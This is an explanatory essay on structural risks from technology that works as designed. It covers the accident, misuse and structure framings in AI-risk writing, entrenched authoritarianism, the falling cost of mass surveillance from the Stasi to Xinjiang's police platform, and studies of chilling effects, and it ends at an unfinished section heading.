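# Structural risks from technologies that work as designed: surveillance, entrenched authoritarianism and power beyond correction

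## What is a structural risk, and what does "working as designed" mean?

A structural risk arises because a technology changes the incentives and power relations people act within, so changing one actor's behaviour would barely lower it. For example, fossil fuels warm the climate even when every engine runs properly and no driver means any harm, and one driver who gives up the car makes almost no difference. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the term around 2019 and have used it for arms races, monopolies and the loss of privacy. It also fits much of the worry about cheap mass surveillance and concentrated power, because neither requires a technology to malfunction. A technology is working as designed when it does what its builders and operators intend, within its expected error rates. A camera network that correctly names the people it films is working as designed, regardless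 of what a government later does with the names.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Discussions of AI risk have mostly divided harms into misuse and accidents, an approach that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called prevailing in the field in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse means that people use a system unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, had already defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge from machine learning systems. People who worry about misuse want to restrict access and punish offenders, while those who worry about accidents want systems that engineers can understand and that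 hold up in unfamiliar conditions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the tool or the machine that went wrong. As a counterexample, they cite one prominent interpretation of the First World War, in which Europe's railways helped to cause the war and widen it. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly, and had to mobilise everything or nothing. Many scholars think the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, and these timetables would have made defensive caution look like preparation for attack. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism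 than as proof that it operated in 1914.

From this they drew two questions. One is how a technology affects structure, and in particular whether it pushes even competent and well-meaning people toward harmful or risky choices. If AI made it easier to track a state's missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve AI at all. Privacy can erode in a similar way if AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

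The other question is how structure affects the technology. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Less pressure on the engineers might have helped prevent the death, as might better engineers.

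The structural view differs from the other two on whether the risk would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently. For misuse and accidents, it usually would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would not. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind that Dafoe co-wrote, uses this counterfactual to define structural risks. It defines them as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented.

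### Three cases from one police force

Take a hypothetical police force that runs face recognition on street cameras.

The system compares footage of a robbery with its database and returns the face of a man who was at home that evening, and officers arrest him. This is an accident, because an engineer could have prevented it by setting a stricter threshold for a match, or a detective by checking where the man was. It can happen even when the system is working as designed, since every such system makes some false matches and its builders expect them. A structural explanation becomes relevant if wrongful arrests continue because the police force rewards arrests and gives nobody time to check the matches.

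Next, an officer searches for a former partner's face to find out where she spends her evenings. Every result is correct, but the force forbids such searches, so this is misuse. The stalking through the system stops if the force dismisses the officer or if an access log triggers an alarm.

Then thousands of people march against the government, and the system correctly identifies all of them. The police force stores the list as the law allows. Nobody arrests anyone, so a register of incidents (discrete events with a time and a place) would have nothing to record. Appointing a scrupulous chief or retraining the engineers would leave the marchers identifiable, and the next chief would inherit the list. If a supplier refuses the contract on principle, a rival may take it. Some marchers may stay at home next time, and some philosophers would say that the state already dominates them, because it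 could interfere with them at will. The harm lies in a changed relation between a government and its opponents, and accuracy makes it worse, because a system that failed to recognise half the crowd would threaten the marchers less.

A weakness of the test is that it depends on what counts as one agent. A parliament that banned face recognition at protests would be, in a sense, one agent, and the ban would remove most of the danger. If any body that can make rules for everyone counts as an agent, few risks are structural. The test works only when "one agent" means a person or organisation acting within the existing rules, which is how both papers apply it. A ban then counts as a structural remedy, because it changes many people's behaviour together. Even with this definition, whether a risk is structural is a matter of degree, because one change can lower a risk by a tenth or by half and nobody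 has set a cut-off.

### Where the chain begins

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into three categories by where they start. "Antecedent structural causes" are pressures that exist before the hazard, as when a developer releases an untested model because a competitor is close behind. With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and society changes in response. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that polarise voters and sensing systems that unsettle nuclear deterrence. "Deleterious feedback loops" are causes that reinforce each other. For example, companies race and cut corners on safety, states treat the race as a matter of national security and invest more, and the new money speeds up the race.

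These are Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions with a feedback loop added, and they also apply to surveillance. A city might buy cameras because its neighbours have them. The cameras make it harder to organise opposition, and a government that faces less opposition can more easily pay for more cameras. The scheme doesn't provide the evidence needed to show whether any real government has followed this course. Kilian concedes that sorting risks in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others. Some of the examples are also weaker than the categories they illustrate. The account of recommendation algorithms, for instance, relies on what is "widely believed" about their role in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election.

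Kilian adapted the scheme from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone. They mainly advised treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, and only secondarily as a class of risks. On that view, one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given danger compared with other measures, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

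### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Structural harms tend to build up slowly, which affects how bad people think they could become. An existential risk is a possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observed that most writers picture such a risk as decisive, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. In the alternative, accumulative type, a series of smaller disruptions weakens the systems a society relies on, until an event the society would once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

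Kasirzadeh developed the idea through a thought experiment set in 2040. In this scenario, AI has filled public debate with fabrications and put many people out of work. Surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies and produced a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they think someone may be watching. People have lost trust in institutions. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and markets, public order and international peace fail one after another.

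One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly but gives little reason to think the world could not recover from one. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring and simulation, most of which researchers have yet to do. The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is useful in practice because the two call for different controls. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced systems, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch a sector and share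 what they find.

A lasting surveillance state would also develop gradually, but with a different outcome. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance helps make society fragile, whereas the fear about entrenched authoritarianism is that surveillance could make a bad political order too stable.

### Is repression simply misuse?

An autocrat who uses face recognition to hunt dissidents intends to harm them, so calling the risk "structural" can sound evasive. Such an autocrat fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own account of misuse as unethical use, with malice as the clearest case. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, similarly places the argument that concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control under the theme of human misuse, power and governance.

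Shah and colleagues' definition gives a different result, because it limits misuse to harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If a security ministry orders a system for finding dissidents from a firm that builds it for that purpose, the ministry is acting as the developer intended, so its use falls outside the definition. The definition is sensible for a company that worries about its customers. It fits badly where customer and developer want the same thing, since it would be odd to conclude that the ministry has misused nothing.

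The objection is partly right. The order to arrest a dissident is misuse in any ordinary sense, and the person who gives it is to blame. But if that person dies and a successor inherits the cameras, the files and a judiciary that cannot refuse, the danger falls only a little, and what remains is structural. In a regime where repression depends on one ruler's desire for it, that ruler's death would reduce the danger much more, and "misuse" is the better description. Each regime therefore has to be judged separately.

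David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", and that dividing risks into accidents and misuse hides this. In his view, calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the outcome. He expected reckless and negligent deployment by people willing to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

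Several readers disagreed about the wording. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, and added that "structural" was the term that seemed to imply that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The warning is fair, because the minister, the police chief and the camera supplier could each say that the system would have been installed without them. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse them, because the one-agent test measures how much a risk would fall, not who behaved badly.

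In the discussion under the *Clarifications* post, a commenter objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, since the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake made the car less safe. The respondent agreed that it was only partly an accident and questioned the categories themselves: harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture of all three, and it is unclear what it would mean to call one of them "mostly" responsible. The discussion also produced a finer scale, borrowed from law. It descends from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident, which nobody could have expected the person to foresee. A police force that installs cameras to catch thieves, knowing that they will also keep lawful protesters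 at home, is a case of oblique intent, which neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes well.

The categories are therefore poor at sorting events but more useful for choosing remedies. One of Krueger's readers used guns as an example: safety protocols help against mishandled props on a film set, legislation and security against school shootings, and international relations against war. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk are "not a categorization", that real cases will often mix them, and that they drew the lines where the countermeasures differ. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, went further and replaced the single list with seven dimensions, so that one risk can score on several and draw remedies from each. Intentional harm calls for checks on customers, and unintentional harm calls for analysis of failures. A separate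 dimension distinguishes a system that fails at something people want, as in the wrongful arrest, from one that succeeds at something they do not want, as in the list of marchers.

Krueger granted only that the distinction might help in "some very limited contexts". His doubt is partly justified for the structural category. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their paper because each tends to need its own approach, often with new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create. Classifying a risk as structural is therefore less useful for finding a solution than for identifying who cannot solve the problem alone.

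### Authoritarianism, entrenchment and "beyond correction"

Political scientists commonly define authoritarianism as a type of regime with limited pluralism, limited political competition or an executive that escapes accountability. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites Juan Linz's 1964 study of Spain, whose definition included vague executive powers that routinely exceed democratic limits. Such definitions let researchers count regimes and compare how long they last, but they are less useful when an agency in a functioning democracy collects data in secret and misleads the legislature about it.

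For such cases, the political scientist Marlies Glasius proposed defining authoritarianism by what people do. *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018) lists three faults in defining it as a type of regime: the definition covers whatever is left over once democracy has been described, focuses too much on elections, and limits authoritarianism to states. *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius, 2018) instead defines it as patterns of action "designed to sabotage accountability", which can occur within a democracy, a city government or an international body. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere Prologue* (2018) distinguishes these from illiberal practices, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity, and gives the US National Security Agency's secret mass data-gathering as an example of both.

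Sania and colleagues also work with practices. They examined six AI systems, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, for six characteristics: coercive force in the hands of the executive, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist mainly for show, control of information, repression before any opposition has formed, and the exclusion of particular groups. They found the enabling features in democracies and autocracies alike, in varying configurations, although they had expected sharp differences between types of regime. They chose the systems partly for their public documentation, so the result shows that such features can occur in a democracy, but not how often they do.

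The two practice-based accounts differ on intention. Glasius requires an intent to sabotage accountability. Sania and colleagues also include fragmented systems, in which responsibility is spread so thinly among agencies, suppliers and users that nobody answers for the result, whether or not anyone planned it. This broader usage includes structural harm, but it can also stretch "authoritarian" to cover ordinary bureaucratic muddle, so it is safer to call the muddle a condition that authoritarian practices can exploit.

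Neither kind of definition implies that the arrangement will last. Entrenchment is a fall in the chance that anyone can remove those in power or reverse their decisions. For example, if a government's chance of losing each election fell from 40 to 10 per cent, it would have entrenched itself, but it would still probably lose at least one of ten elections at those odds. Entrenched power is beyond correction only when no group inside or outside the regime can realistically reverse it. Much of the literature calls this "lock-in".

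*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a similar endpoint for the whole species. Under permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may go on living in comfort. This can happen without a disaster, as authority passes to AI-mediated systems, human agency erodes, the means of restoration disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument, and that handing over authority does not establish the endpoint while people can still take it back. Similarly, anyone who claims that a surveillance state would last forever needs to explain why courts, rivals, defectors, rebels and foreign governments would all fail to dislodge its rulers, and not just list everything those rulers control.

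## How has surveillance become cheap enough to cover everyone?

Surveillance has become cheap because machines now do most of the work that governments used to pay people to do. The work has five steps: collecting information, identifying the person it concerns, linking it to other records about that person, interpreting the result, and acting on it. The slowest step limits the rest, so when a technology makes one step cheaper, another becomes the limit. For example, police can do little with a recording of a crowd if nobody can put names to the faces. Once they have the names, the list is still of little use unless officers are free to visit the people on it.

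### When every step took people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) relied on human labour for every stage of its surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts its strength in the 1980s at about 85,000 regular employees, or 0.5 per cent of the population, and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84 per cent. Together they made up roughly one in 75 East Germans. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers selected them, generally turning volunteers away, and met them regularly in secret.

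A Stasi informer knew whose conversation they had heard, so they collected the information and identified the speaker at the same time. Officers then had to read the reports, compare them with the files and decide what they meant. Wiretaps still required a lot of work. Lichter and colleagues mention two million bugged telephone conversations, and somebody had to listen to a call before it was of any use. Coverage was also uneven, with about one resident in 830 actively spying for the Stasi in the most thinly covered county and about one in 97 in the most densely covered.

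Computers removed these costs one at a time. Collecting records became cheap when phones, bank cards and cameras began to produce them as a by-product of daily life. Identifying people became cheap with number-plate readers, face recognition and compulsory identity cards. In the United States, cameras from the company Flock Safety scan twenty billion vehicles a month, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, and the system can alert an officer to a match within seconds. Linking records became cheap once separate databases used the same identifier, such as a national identity number, because a computer could then join them into one profile of a person, a process called data fusion. Interpreting the records remained a human job the longest, because a simple program can detect that a car has crossed a border, but until recently only a person could follow what two friends meant in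 a long conversation.

### The price of following one person

The best-known price comparison covers a small part of surveillance, finding out where somebody goes. Bankston and Soltani (2014) made it in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, in response to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. They estimated how much it would cost federal agents to track someone for 28 days by other methods, counting an agent's time at 50 dollars an hour.

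| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the network operator | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

These prices are old (the phone companies' fees date from 2009), but the reason for the gap between them still holds. A beeper has a range of only a few miles, so two agents must stay in a car nearby for as long as the surveillance lasts. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it, and the service fee is about 40 dollars a month, so longer surveillance adds almost nothing to the cost. Phone tracking doesn't require anyone to install anything.

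Bankston and Soltani argue that the expense of surveillance used to act as an unwritten limit on the police. American law let officers follow anyone on a public road, but they could afford to do it for weeks only in important cases, which left everyone else protected. The legal scholar Harry Surden had called such barriers "structural" rights to privacy, meaning that physical and technical obstacles supply them (a different use of the word from "structural risk"). In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Because no law establishes these practical protections, they can disappear without a legislature voting to remove them.

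When the court ruled, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. At five agents per target, following that many people covertly would have taken 15,000 agents at any one time, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed.

Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to add a legal protection whenever a new surveillance technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, to replace the protection that high costs had provided. The Supreme Court had earlier refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional in itself. Bankston and Soltani replied that efficiency is welcome but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. They conceded that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on which techniques are compared, since two successive fivefold price cuts might each avoid triggering the rule, though together they make surveillance 25 times cheaper. The large cost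 difference is less open to dispute than the threshold, because following a suspect with five cars costs 770 times as much as GPS tracking, and no plausible error in an agent's salary would close that gap.

Their figures exclude equipment and, more importantly, the cost of reviewing what the tracker collects. That cost is modest for location data, but it used to make up most of the cost of monitoring conversations.

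### Reading fifty million people's messages

Suppose a government wants to read everything that 50 million people write, and each person writes 5,000 tokens a day, or about 3,750 English words. A token is the fragment of text that a language model processes. A human would need about 15 minutes to read one person's daily writing, so reading everyone's would take 12.5 million hours a day. The government would need about 1.6 million readers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. They would make up about 3 per cent of the population, six times the share of East Germans on the Stasi's regular staff.

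A language model would have to process 250 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $25,000 a day, or about 18 cents per person per year. Even at a hundred times that price, the bill would be $2.5 million a day, and the human readers would have to work for $1.60 a day each to match it.

The sum leaves out several things:

- **Access.** The government needs the messages in readable form. It can compel the companies that carry them, but where end-to-end encryption keeps even those companies from reading the text, it has to get at the phone itself.
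- **Storage.** This is cheap for text. A day's messages from all 50 million people would come to roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Audio and video would take far more.
- **Context.** The price covers one reading of each message. Comparing it with last month's messages, or with those of the writer's friends, means processing more text.
- **Follow-up.** Suppose, again for illustration, that the model flags one person in a thousand each day, and that checking each one takes an officer two hours. The 50,000 checks would occupy 12,500 officers full time. Even at 50 dollars a day each, they would cost 25 times as much as the reading.

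Some people who have followed mass surveillance closely think the decisive change is that collected data has become cheap to interpret. Ball (2026), who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, all it could show was that the system had caught one donation of 8,500 dollars to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball argues that existing language models could do the analysis in real time, so whether a country has pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". The article relies on interviews and an imagined crackdown in an American city, so it is evidence of what a government could learn about people if it chose to. It does not establish that any government reads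 everyone's messages this way.

### Inside the Xinjiang platform

The best-documented attempt to join all five steps began before language models were good enough to help. Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to watch a population that includes 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The system grew out of deadly riots in 2009, after which officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs. Police databases were not connected at the time. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how officials then set out to combine data from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded details of suspects' relatives going back three generations.

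Most of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central servers, so they could learn what information the app prompts officers to enter and which alerts it can display, but much less about how the central system selects its targets.

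The platform collects some data automatically. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go, and petrol stations record who fills which car. The platform also draws on data about electricity use and parcel deliveries. Gates at certain checkpoints copy the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walk through, without telling them. Officials type in the rest during home visits and street stops, including a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious activities. The platform links all of it to the person's national identity number.

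Much of the system appears to consist of simple if-then rules. It raises an alert if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, if a phone drops out of contact, if somebody stays abroad "too long", or if a person's relative gets a new phone number. Officers must also record whether people use any of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp and many services that hide a user's traffic. The police can therefore treat an attempt to avoid data collection as grounds for suspicion.

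An alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". If a household has used an unusual amount of electricity, the officer receives the dates and the meter reading, goes to ask why, and picks an answer from a menu. The options include new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate in depth and sends the form back, which adds to the household's profile. When a checkpoint flags someone, the app can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. The app also logs the officers' own locations and scores their performance.

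Human Rights Watch concluded that the system may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise. Identity numbers and simple rules were enough to cover a whole region, which suggests that surveillance on this scale does not require expensive technology.

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) drew on a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, with close to 250 million rows. Over about two years, police there gathered nearly 11 million text messages and stopped people at checkpoints more than two million times. Much of this still took human effort. In one neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, officers at 40 small police stations plugged 2,057 people's phones into scanning devices in a single week and found no suspects.

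An app that residents had to install did the same job without the officers. It checked the files on each phone against a police list of about 50,000 banned ones, using a short code computed from each file's contents. Human Rights Watch (2023) found records of nearly 11 million such searches over nine months, covering 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people. The searches produced matches on roughly 1,400 phones, and more than half of the distinct files that matched were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

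Kang traced some of the software to Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's i2 police-analysis program and, according to leaked emails, copied it. Human Rights Watch had earlier identified a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor as the platform's supplier. Both accounts could be true if the system had several suppliers, but how the parts fit together is still unclear. Kang also reports that a local official in a district office clicked a button marked "Push Alert", and the screen filled with the names of people whom the police would detain and interrogate.

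### The step that still needs people

Acting on the information is now the most expensive step, at least when it means sending someone to a door. In one case in the Ürümqi database, officers received an alert from the platform ordering them to investigate a chat group that had offered free travel to a relative of a supposed extremist. They rounded up one man who had never heard of the group, wrote that they had no suspicions about him, but still sent his phone to a specialist unit and arranged for a party official to keep visiting his home. Human Rights Watch quotes an official who described colleagues' eyes as "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the work the platform required, and its researchers questioned how long such labour-intensive investigations could continue.

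Xinjiang's surveillance system is one of the most automated in the world, but it still needed a large workforce. The region recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, fingerprints and face scans, according to Kang, and since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households. Together they outnumber the Stasi's employees and informers. The comparison is rough, since many of them had other duties and spent much of their time collecting data that phones and cameras could later supply.

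Intensive control of a few people is expensive too. Kang followed the case of the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who kept trying to petition Beijing over the seizure of their land. The police put the cost of stopping them at about $37,000. At the illustrative price above, the same money could pay for a language model to read 200,000 people's messages for a year.

A government that is willing to pay can nevertheless act on a very large scale. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, obtained a police bulletin from June 2017, when the platform named 24,412 "suspicious" people in one week. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to proceed with 5,508. Some of those named had died, and other people were using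 their identity cards. The backlog is evidence of a limit on how many people the authorities could act against, but they still detained two-thirds of the list, which shows how far a state can raise that limit by building camps and hiring police. Ball is therefore right that budgets matter, though reading the messages would use very little of the money.

Some of the strain on police described in the records came from interpreting information, and language models could now relieve it. Police in one Ürümqi district complained that informants were submitting "filler" tips to raise their numbers, such as reports of children urinating in a lift or people losing money on crabs bought online, and that sorting these tips took a lot of staff time. A model could discard them in seconds, leaving officers more time for visits and arrests.

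Machines can also do some of the enforcement, mainly by refusing people passage. Alim (not his real name), a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that he set off an alarm when he tried to enter a shopping mall a week after his release. Police took him to the station and advised him to avoid public places. Later, on the way back from a water park, he set off another alarm at a checkpoint, and officers questioned him again. He then stayed home for weeks, and no one had to guard him.

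## How does surveillance change people who are never punished?

People can give up lawful acts because they think they may be watched, even if the authorities never punish anyone. This is called the chilling effect. Alim, the former detainee who stayed at home after setting off alarms, had reason to expect more trouble, but the effect can also reach people whom the police have never approached. Researchers have found it in web traffic and in a randomised experiment. Most of the effects measured in experiments are small, and it is less clear how long they last.

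### Why people hold back

The usual explanation is that people avoid risk. Someone who considers looking up "dirty bomb" online may believe that the search leaves a record but not know what would follow. Suppose the answer is worth one dollar to them, and landing on a watch list would cost them 50,000 dollars in lost work and legal fees. They would do better to skip the search if they thought the chance of being listed was above one in 50,000. Few people calculate like this, but the example shows why a remote danger can discourage an act with a small private benefit. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to everyone else of having informed voters.

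The idea of a chilling effect became prominent in American law in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court struck down vague laws that discouraged lawful speech. On this legal account, people keep quiet because they fear a penalty. The legal scholar Jon Penney thinks this account explains too little. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a book on the subject, Penney argues that people under observation mostly conform. They do what they believe others would do or expect, often without noticing, so surveillance shapes what people say and do as well as silencing them. Observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is watching all strengthen the effect.

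One of Penney's examples is Chula Vista, California, where emergency dispatchers have sent drones about 20,000 times since 2018. Some residents say they are afraid to use their own back gardens. Sitting in a garden is legal, so fear of prosecution is a poor explanation for avoiding it.

If people change their behavior because they fear punishment, they should avoid only what the authorities might punish, and should relax once the danger has gone. If conformity is the cause, they should also give up things no official cares about, and the habit could outlast the regime. Penney adds that conformity can make people more extreme when their own group is extreme. That is plausible, but a theory that allows for people becoming either more restrained or more extreme is hard to test unless researchers identify the group's norm beforehand.

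### Searches and page views after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The public learned much more that month about surveillance that was already happening, which gave researchers a chance to study the effect of awareness.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. The subjects came from keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate how sensitive each topic was, for instance by saying whether they would delete their browser history after reading about it.

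The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measures the gap between them at the time of the disclosures. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports an immediate drop in traffic of over 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30 per cent and adds that traffic fell further for the topics people had rated most sensitive. One would expect that pattern if worry about being watched kept readers away.

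The Signpost points out that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. A gradual move would change the slope of the trend line, but Penney found a sudden break in it. A more serious problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before the disclosures, so some of the drop could have come from readers losing interest in terrorism as that story faded.

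Marthews and Tucker (2017) studied Google searches in 41 countries, using 523,340 observations of neutral terms, terms that might interest a government, and terms that were merely embarrassing. They found that searches for both kinds of sensitive term fell significantly, by 5 per cent according to the Signpost. The fall in embarrassing searches fits Penney's account better than the legal one, since no government was likely to prosecute anyone for them.

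People probably made some of those searches elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. People who switched still got their answers, so the fall in Google searches overstates how much they gave up. The two studies also used different websites, terms and methods, and their figures were as far apart as 5 and 30 per cent, so neither should be treated as the size of the chilling effect.

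### A randomised experiment

Researchers could not choose at random who heard about Snowden, but *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned reminders of data collection. The researchers published their plan for the experiment in advance and recruited 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks in 2023, each participant received up to 19 prompts, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic. Each prompt had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning data collection. On abortion, for example, the ordinary article described new bans in American states, while the other version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they worried how their data might be used.

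The reminders made people less comfortable. On a five-point scale, comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points. The odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13 per cent for searching for information and by 23 per cent for answering a personal question. These figures compare how someone responded after a reminder with how the same person responded without one.

The researchers also tested whether participants who happened to receive more reminders were less comfortable on average over the six weeks than those who received fewer. They were somewhat less comfortable searching for information, but there was no significant difference for opinions or personal questions. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a reaction in the moment, but little evidence that repeated reminders make people more cautious in general.

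It doesn't give good evidence against a lasting change either. Most participants received close to 13 reminders, so the number varied too little for a precise comparison. If reminders had only a momentary effect of 0.17 points, someone reminded every time would average 0.17 points lower than someone never reminded. The estimated difference was 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about half a point. That is compatible with no effect, a purely momentary effect, or a considerably larger one.

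Festic and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would feel posting an opinion, but didn't require them to post it. The other two measures came closer to behaviour, since participants who said they were happy to search had to paste in a link, and those who were uneasy about a personal question could decline to answer it. But this was a university study, and in later focus groups some participants said they trusted the university and held back more in ordinary life. The control group also lived with constant data collection and scored an average of 3.69 out of 5 for feeling watched, compared with 3.77 for the group given a reminder, so the experiment tested a slight increase in a feeling people already had.

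Surveys that ask people about their habits produce much bigger numbers. Penney cites one of more than 2,200 American social media users, in which 42 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from users' profiles. Some of them surely had, but reporting caution is easier than practising it, and these surveys don't show what people actually stopped doing.

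### People who adapt or resist

Hong Kong should be a strong test, because the national security law brought a real threat of prison. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 residents before and after the law took effect and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and people who did so were more politically engaged. A survey of this size could miss a modest effect, and people afraid of the law might not answer candidly. Still, the result shows that fear does not always silence people, at least while they can control who sees what they write.

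Learning about data collection doesn't necessarily have a chilling effect. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students about it and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Festic and colleagues saw rare cases of a "warming effect", in which reminders made people more comfortable. They suggest that some people react to a threat to their freedom by asserting that freedom.

People may also get used to being watched. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) examines two pilot surveillance projects in China that coincided with national social surveys. Compliance rose when the surveillance was new, then fell back as people got used to it and revised their view of the risks. Strengthening the surveillance did not restore the initial effect. A change seen in the weeks after a system is switched on may therefore not last. However, a government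 could make the danger seem real again by punishing a few people. The effects of surveillance on protest and on a regime's survival need separate evidence.

### What the Stasi left behind

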